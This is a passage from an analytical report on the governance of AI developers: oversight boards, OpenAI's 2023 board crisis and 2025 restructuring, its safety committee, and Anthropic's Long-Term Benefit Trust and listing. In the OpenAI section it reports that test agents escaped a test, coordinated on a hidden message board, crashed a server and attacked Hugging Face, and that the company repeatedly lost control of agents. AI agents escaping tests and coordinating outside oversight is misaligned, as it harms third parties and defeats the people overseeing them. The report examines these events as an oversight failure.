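| Body | Right to sue | Money | Appointments | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health panel | None | Yearly budget from DeepMind | DeepMind had the final say | Yes, later with notice |
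| Google's 2019 council | None | From Google | Google | Google was to publish a summary |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Narrower than the directors believed | From the company | Disputed; the owner prevailed in practice | Disputed; the board alleges censorship |
| Dow Jones committee | Had a contract, but did not sue over Brauchli | From the owner | Buyer and seller agreed on the first members | Yes, in the *Journal* |
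| Meta's Oversight Board | Relies on Meta's promise to comply | Trust funded by Meta | Meta chose the first leaders; trustees appoint members | Yes |

Control of appointments seems to have mattered most. The Ben & Jerry's board had a contract, a foundation and two decades of experience, but it became much less valuable to the founders once the owner could decide who was eligible to serve. A stronger agreement would have let the independent directors choose their successors, required their consent to any new eligibility rule, and stated that former directors could challenge their removal.

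The right to sue matters too, but courts are slow. The Ben & Jerry's lawsuit of November 2024 took 21 months to reach the August 2026 ruling, while Magnum removed most of the board in less than two months. A frontier developer could train and release several models in 21 months. An oversight body for AI would need a contract that kept its members in place and paused the disputed work until a court ruled. The owner would resist this term, because a body with a weak case could then delay an important model for months.

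Independent funding prevents an owner from withholding money from an oversight body it dislikes, though even a fully funded body may have very little power. The DeepMind Health reviewers had to ask DeepMind for the extra £9,315 they had spent, which DeepMind was happy to pay. A lawsuit against Alphabet would have cost far more, and DeepMind would hardly have paid for it. Meta's trust partly solves this problem, but it will eventually need more money from Meta.

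The right to publish mainly helped keep the public informed. Because the DeepMind Health reviewers could speak freely, anyone could read their warning about Alphabet five months before Google took over the Streams team. Publication also made small failures embarrassing enough to fix. It did not stop Google from taking over the team or News Corporation from replacing its editor, because neither company depended on the critics for money or permission. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that publishing would be harder at a frontier developer.

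Even with all four rights, these bodies would have overseen managers whom the owner had chosen and could replace. None of them could dismiss the chief executive, a power that OpenAI gave its nonprofit board.

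## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, whom the investors could not remove, had the kind of legal control that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for. They could dismiss the chief executive without the investors' approval, and they did so on November 17. Within five days they had reinstated him, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

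### A board above the investors

Donations fell far short of what OpenAI's computers cost, so in 2019 the nonprofit created what it called a capped-profit company, a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors came second, and OpenAI advised them in writing to think of their money almost as a donation. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when the mission might conflict with investors' interests. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft, the largest investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology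 that excluded AGI, so the directors could in principle withhold a system from Microsoft by deciding that it was AGI.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, although it was investing another $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers. The directors chose their own successors, so no owner could replace them the way Magnum later replaced the board of Ben & Jerry's. But the outside directors worked part-time and depended on the executives for information.

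### Altman's dismissal and return

Three directors left the board during 2023 and nobody replaced them. Of the six who remained, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

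The board told Microsoft only minutes before the announcement and gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done. Investors spent the weekend pressing for his return. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. The same day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

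Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If most of the staff left, little of that value would remain for Thrive to buy.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal.

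### Two accounts of what went wrong

Toner explained the decision on a podcast in May 2024. She said that Altman had made the board's work difficult for years by withholding information and sometimes lying. According to Toner, the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. He also gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures on several occasions. She said that after she co-wrote a paper he considered critical of OpenAI, he lied to other directors to get her off the board. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them.

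Sutskever had reached a similar view of Altman. He later testified in a lawsuit that he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

The new board defended Altman. According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. In *The Economist*, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims and said they had found Altman forthcoming. They added that ChatGPT had seemed a modest research project at the time, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

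The dispute over safety is partly about what the word means. The directors may not have feared any particular model, but a part-time board can judge a company's safety only if it can believe the chief executive. If Toner's account is right, the loss of trust was itself a safety problem, whereas Taylor and Summers's account would mean that the old board misjudged an honest executive and nearly destroyed the company. Outsiders cannot tell from the review which account is right, because OpenAI never published it in full.

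### Why legal control was not enough

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor, so they risked having full legal control of a company with almost no staff. OpenAI's employees could move to Microsoft, which already had a licence to their technology and owned the computers it ran on. Nadella said that week that Microsoft could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. DeepMind's founders had been in a weaker position in 2017, because staff who followed them would have left Google's code and computers behind.

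*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the episode to argue that OpenAI's founders had guarded against the wrong people. Amoral drift is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for how public companies tend to drop their social commitments over time. They argue that it starts with shareholders who care about more than money but don't feel responsible for the result of a vote.

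Suppose a shareholder owns $1,000 of shares in a company that avoids polluting. A bidder who would let it pollute offers her $1,200. Preventing the pollution is worth $300 to her, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter, refusing is worth about three cents to her, and she sells. The directors can foresee this, so they may start polluting first to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise profit, though Hart and Zingales think they are mistaken.

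The usual remedies for profit pressure take power from shareholders, for example by giving it to a charitable foundation's board. OpenAI had done this more thoroughly than almost any company, but it did not help, because the pressure in 2023 came mainly from employees and a supplier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they are not traditional shareholders but have a large stake in future profits. AI companies depend on them more than most companies do, because skilled researchers are scarce and few firms own enough computers. The chapter predicts that Anthropic will drift towards profit for the same reason.

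An OpenAI employee was in much the same position as the shareholder. One signature would hardly change the outcome, and by Monday evening anyone who refused to sign might have ended up with few colleagues and shares worth very little. So the near-unanimous letter doesn't prove that nearly everyone thought the board was wrong.

But it doesn't prove that the employees acted for money either. They had lost a leader many of them admired, and the board would not tell them why. If the directors had had a respected successor ready, shown the staff their evidence and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, they might have kept enough people to carry on. This would have been risky, because a leak would have given Altman time to organise his supporters. The chapter explains why a board like OpenAI's is always likely to meet resistance, but it does not show that this board had to lose.

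Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School see the overseers themselves as the main danger. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they object to companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to give up. In the abstract, reproduced by LexBlog, they count only one earlier case, the board of Ben & Jerry's, and say it harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

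The events of 2023 give them some support. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, most of OpenAI's researchers would have ended up in an ordinary company with no duty to humanity, because of a board that was trying to protect that duty. But Ben & Jerry's is only one case, and it differs from OpenAI in important ways. Its board could not dismiss the chief executive and eventually lost its seats to the owner, so one could also conclude that the board had too little power. Someone who fears a catastrophe would also accept some losses for investors, since OpenAI's structure was created to make that choice.

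### The settlement of October 2025

After Altman returned, OpenAI tried to remove the limits on investors' profits. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects.

DeepMind's founders had negotiated with their own employer, but OpenAI had to negotiate with state attorneys general. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of OpenAI's recapitalization on October 9, 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's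 attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities that hold assets in his state, also examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, but in a letter to Bonta that month it still insisted that it was meeting all its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

The two officials agreed not to object in late October 2025, in return for about twenty commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms:

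- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of share, Class N. This gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs its written approval for a sale, a change of mission or most new shares with a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They have to ignore shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh.
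- A committee of the foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee, oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
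- At least one more director must serve on the foundation's board alone within a year.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation |
| Investors' returns | Limited | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Everything above the limits | About 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares |
| Directors' duty | To the mission | To the mission alone on safety and security; otherwise to balance it with shareholders' interests |
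| Who declares AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel |

The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how the foundation would remain independent. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a coalition of critics said the outcome still contradicted OpenAI's charitable purpose but was much better than the first plan, mainly because of the rule on safety decisions.

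The attorney general can enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end it alone. That gives the public a better-funded defender than any body at DeepMind or Ben & Jerry's had. However, the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to reduce the shares' powers, but it does not need his permission. He would need a legal ground to stop it.

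The rule on safety decisions also leaves room for competitive pressure. It bars directors from approving a release to raise the share price, but a director could sincerely argue that a release serves the mission because falling behind a less careful rival would be bad for humanity, or because revenue pays for safety research.

### The new terms with Microsoft

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent. Under the terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, slightly more than the foundation. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) explains that these shares do not let Microsoft appoint directors. Microsoft had no votes in 2023 either, but its offer of jobs still helped defeat the board.

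The main change was to what happens when OpenAI claims to have built AGI. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The directors could have used this to keep a dangerous system out of Microsoft's products, but OpenAI would also have gained commercially from an early declaration. Under the 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts has to verify any such claim. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It keeps access to confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first.

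The panel therefore settles a commercial question and has no power to stop a training run or a release. The companies did not name its members or say who would choose them. Its work became less important in April 2026, when the companies revised the contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to last until the panel verified AGI, but they now continue until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves.

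Two other terms probably made it harder for OpenAI to slow down. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it could become a direct competitor with enormous resources. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services, and it needs new products to sell to pay for them.

### What the committee knows

Kolter and his colleagues have a right to information, but they work part-time. A review by Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence in September 2026 that they had their own staff, although the foundation had hired people to run its grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety and described the foundation as a grantmaking organisation.

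In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. OpenAI recognised that its agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face only after the company disclosed the attack.

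*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Either the committee lacked the information it needed, or it knew about the warnings and judged badly in letting the tests continue. A body with two or three engineers who read incident reports every day might have asked questions in June.

OpenAI put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation and has since added safeguards. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In November it also agreed to give four outside groups, including METR, deep access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see training data, source code and unreleased models. Their findings could partly make up for the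 committee's lack of staff if the committee gets them early and in full.

### What the committee can stop

Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay to a model twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had resisted. No oversight body at DeepMind is known to have achieved as much. But OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long, or what it lost by waiting. A company may readily agree to wait two weeks for better test results and still resist a halt that would let Anthropic or Google overtake it.

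The committee also enters late in the process. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker points out that the chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee oversees that decision and can overrule it. So the person with the most reason to want the release makes the first decision, and to stop it the committee has to overrule a chief executive whom an earlier board failed to remove.

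How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI must wait for the committee's approval. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI needs the committee's consent for each release, a slow or poorly informed committee delays the model, but if the committee can only object, OpenAI can release the model unless the committee learns of a problem in time. The contract that defines the right is not public. In its November account of safety reviews, OpenAI wrote only that the committee "may" oversee its decisions.

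The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were running on unreleased models in a test. The committee also oversees model development, and its approval right may well extend to training and testing. But the memorandum does not define safety and security, and OpenAI had not published its own definition by September. The halts OpenAI ordered in the summer and autumn of 2026 affected training, but they do not show what the committee could have imposed on an unwilling company.

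### Nine shared directors

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, so most of its directors are supervising themselves. One advantage is that directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than outsiders would. But Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks they will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

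The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano joined the foundation's board on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk substantially if it acted well, and he wanted to bring technical expertise to the committee. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the public to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

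His appointment improved the committee's expertise and gave it another member willing to say that the company may be heading for disaster, but it did not change the majority. If the foundation's board decides by simple majority, the nine shared directors can outvote Kolter and Christiano on any question, including who sits on the committee. The memorandum protects the committee's existence and requires notice before any material change to its authority. It names Kolter as the first chair but doesn't guarantee he will stay. If the committee blocked an important release, the board could replace him with another director who does not sit on the company's board, much as Larkmoor's owner replaced its panel.

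Several directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. None of this proves that a director has put money before safety, but the company's board judges for itself which of its members are independent, and it has not published its standard.

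The foundation itself has a lot to lose from a halt. At the end of 2025 it held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $1.4 billion, or 34 times the $41 million it gave away that year. Its directors could justify avoiding a delay to themselves on the grounds that a higher share price means more money for medical research.

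OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board, because that control comes from the Class N shares. This protects the foundation from a takeover by ordinary shareholders, but not from the pressure from employees and suppliers that decided the outcome in 2023. With a public share price, employees would also see every day what a delay had cost them.

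Brockman has told staff that OpenAI should expect more scrutiny as a public company. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) describes a memo in which he called revenue OpenAI's most important business metric. He also told employees to accept the commercial demands of a well-run company, except where these would undermine OpenAI's mission. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that sales were about 20% below the company's target.

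### Two lawsuits

Elon Musk sued to undo OpenAI's change of structure. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the mission he had helped to fund, and Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) emphasises that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments. The verdict was advisory, but DW reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the claims.

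The jurors decided that any harm to Musk had occurred before cut-off dates ranging from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) quotes his promise to appeal and his complaint that the ruling sets a precedent for looting charities. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury left open whether Microsoft had assisted a breach of trust and whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Under such time limits, a donor who objects to a charity's new structure may have to sue within a few years, before anyone knows how its directors will behave under pressure. For outsiders, the trial's most useful result was probably the testimony, which included Kolter's account of the two delays.

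The state of California has more power to investigate than Musk did. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face, the first such suit by a state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He asked the court to impose penalties and to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely. He based the case on consumer protection and public nuisance law, which he could also have used against a developer without a nonprofit or a safety committee.

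The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" from Christiano, a director of the foundation the state is suing. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). In response to the suit, its spokesman said that every major laboratory has found the same problem and that California was singling OpenAI out, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

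Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been open about the incidents and has worked constructively with his office. If Bonta's account is right, even an official with subpoena powers and a signed agreement could not find out what had happened in OpenAI's tests, and the public had to rely on a committee of part-time directors to know more.

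## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and that Dario Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter. The founders wanted a check that investors would have to accept before putting in money, so that nobody would later need an owner's permission to create one, as DeepMind's founders had. They wrote a first version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the terms of a funding round in 2021, the year Google ended its talks with DeepMind. Two years later, after a redesign with corporate lawyers, it became the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

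The trust holds a special class of Anthropic share, Class T, that pays it nothing but lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's announcement of September 2023, explains why the founders wanted this. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors tend to put shareholders first. Customers and staff can bargain with the company, but the public has no contract with it and would still suffer from an AI disaster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but that alone would not let anyone dismiss directors on the public's behalf. The five trustees can do that, and they have no money in the company.

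The founders also avoided a board as cut off from investors as OpenAI's. The trust's directors sit with founders and an investors' representative on an ordinary board, which makes the major decisions and answers to both shareholders and the trust. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that its leaders tested models for catastrophic dangers instead of hurrying to be first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's legal designers, presents the trust as a way to commit the company to safety while still earning profits for investors.

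### The trustees' powers

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company cannot simply replace them as Google could have replaced DeepMind's reviewers. The trustees do consult Anthropic about new members, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

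The trustees cannot give orders to the company's managers. In December 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, even after it gained the right to choose most of the board. The directors it elects can vote to dismiss the chief executive.

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic promised to notify the trust of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. The announcement does not mention a right to see safety tests, question engineers or hire technical staff. The directors the trust elects have better access, because Delaware law entitles them to inspect the company's records, but they need to know what to ask for.

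The trustees can agree on changes to the trust with either Anthropic's board or its other shareholders. The 2023 design also had what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that people rarely get such a structure right on the first attempt, so it might need to correct a serious mistake. That is sensible, but shareholders could also use the provisions to remove trustees who are doing their job.

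The trust agreement allows enforcement by the company or by groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public cannot sue the trustees for being too timid.

### The founders' share

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on October 26, 2026. Under its terms, the trust elects four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of share, which separate ownership from control:

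| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
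| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing | Yes |

The founders decide by majority vote how to use the single Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore control every general shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

The 2023 announcement described a five-member board on which the trust would choose three directors and ordinary shareholders the other two, with one seat for recent investors. It did not mention a founders' share. The trust has a similar majority today, but investors have lost most of their influence over the other seats to the founders.

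The power to overrule the trust has also shifted. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can now overrule it together, and the employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker emphasises that the structure is hard to change because several parties have to agree. Both can be right, since an outside investor would find it very hard to assemble those parties, while the founders work with them every day. In 2024 the obvious worry was that Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of Anthropic's recent funding, would use their money to weaken the trust. The new terms give much better protection against that, but less against the founders, whom the trustees would have to restrain if Anthropic itself became reckless.

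The Class F share ends once most of the founders have left. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, which slows a hostile takeover. If the trust's own share ends, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit purpose. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but thinks this will happen well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If so, the founders will hold most of the power during the years for which they created the trust.

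### Appointments and empty seats

The trust was slow to use its powers. By December 2023 it could elect one of the five directors, but it did not fill that seat until May 2024, when it chose Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now formed a majority of the board. This was about 17 months before the deadline Anthropic had set in 2023.

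It was not clear who the fourth of these directors was. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston first assumed it was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, although Anthropic had not said at the time that the trust chose him. Kingston later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder. If he was right, the trust's majority depended on one of the people it was meant to check. thezvi, reading the prospectus, also called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

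The trust's directors held a majority for 38 days. Kreps left on May 22, and by Kingston's count the board then had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. The trust has the right to fill four of the seven seats, but its directors can't outvote the shareholders' directors while one of those four seats is empty.

The trust has also had vacancies. Two of the first five trustees, both with particular expertise in the risks of AI, were the first to leave: Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, in April 2024. Two more of the original trustees left in January 2026, when the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. In July the trustees added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight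 Trust* lists four members then, with a fifth still to come, but Kingston later counted only three: Bernanke, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah and the foreign policy specialist Richard Fontaine.

Kingston thinks the trustees represent concerns about economic disruption and foreign policy better than concerns about losing control of AI. He adds that Bernanke has endorsed a book warning about loss of control. But a trustee who takes that danger seriously may still be unable to tell whether a test result is alarming, and the trust has no publicly known technical staff to explain it.

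No public record shows the trust opposing Anthropic's management. It is not known to have objected in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The trustees may have won arguments in private, since part of their job is to advise the company's leaders on critical decisions. But no trustee has described a case like the two delays at OpenAI that Zico Kolter testified about, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trust influences management or just goes along with it.

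### Protection from investors or from founders

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that although stability was a key aim, a similar crisis was possible. Israel's answer may please investors, but if a board can never act against a chief executive whom the staff support, the trust cannot do its job in the cases where it matters most.

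Defenders have a stronger argument about investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. It also warns that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Someone who bought shares after reading these warnings would struggle to claim deception if Anthropic held back a model. The directors' legal duty permits such a delay, and investors cannot vote them out for it.

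The founders might also be better guardians than ordinary shareholders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. No single founder controls the company, because four of the seven have to agree. That is a better safeguard than OpenAI would have had if its founders had given Musk the control he asked for in 2017. But Anthropic's founders could all sincerely make the same mistake, because they have worked together for years and chose to build frontier models in the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders.

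Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could have helped protect the mission or made the trustees less independent. The trustees have since chosen new trustees themselves, but they still learn about the company mostly from the people they oversee.

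Anthropic (2026) emphasises that the trustees hold no shares. But the directors they appoint, who would vote on whether to stop a model, may have a financial interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings held 9,410 shares before the offering, and that a charitable fund he had set up was interested in buying up to $300 million worth. Liddell was considering buying $3 million worth. These are modest sums for Hastings and perhaps for Liddell, and money in a charitable fund cannot make Hastings richer. Still, the trust's design limits the trustees' financial interests more strictly than the directors'.

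Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus on who decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company, and Anthropic could argue that it therefore needs no such rule. But most boards leave product decisions to the chief executive, so a model may be released without the directors' approval.

thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a harsher judgement, that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win people's confidence while it retreats from its commitments. The economist Oliver Hart, whose work on amoral drift predicts that profit will wear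 down a company's social commitments, was one of the signatories. The statement is mainly about Anthropic's conduct, and the trust's critics can fairly ask what the trustees were doing in the meantime.

### What the listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, and issuing more shares will not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

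Investors could still put pressure on the directors without voting, by selling their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of Anthropic's public benefit duties. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

The listing also weakened an ordinary safeguard, the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which is exempt from this requirement, because the trust can elect most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. In this way, the trust's power to elect directors gave a founder more influence over the board. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell.

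In other ways the listing makes the company easier to challenge. Listed companies in the United States must report a director's departure within four business days, so the trust and the founders could not keep a fight over a board seat quiet for long. Shareholders can also sue more easily. Under Delaware law, shareholders suing to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to weigh the public interest normally need 2% of its shares, which would be worth about $30 billion at Anthropic's valuation. In a listed company they need only $2 million worth, which a concerned nonprofit could afford. The shareholders would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it, but a lawsuit could make some internal documents public.

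Anthropic also has cloud computing contracts worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi. That is roughly $1 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. The contracts include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, so two investors with almost no votes are also suppliers that Anthropic can't do without. But Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before the offering. It could afford to hold back a model for months, although its directors might not want to explain the delay to shareholders.

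### Stopping a release

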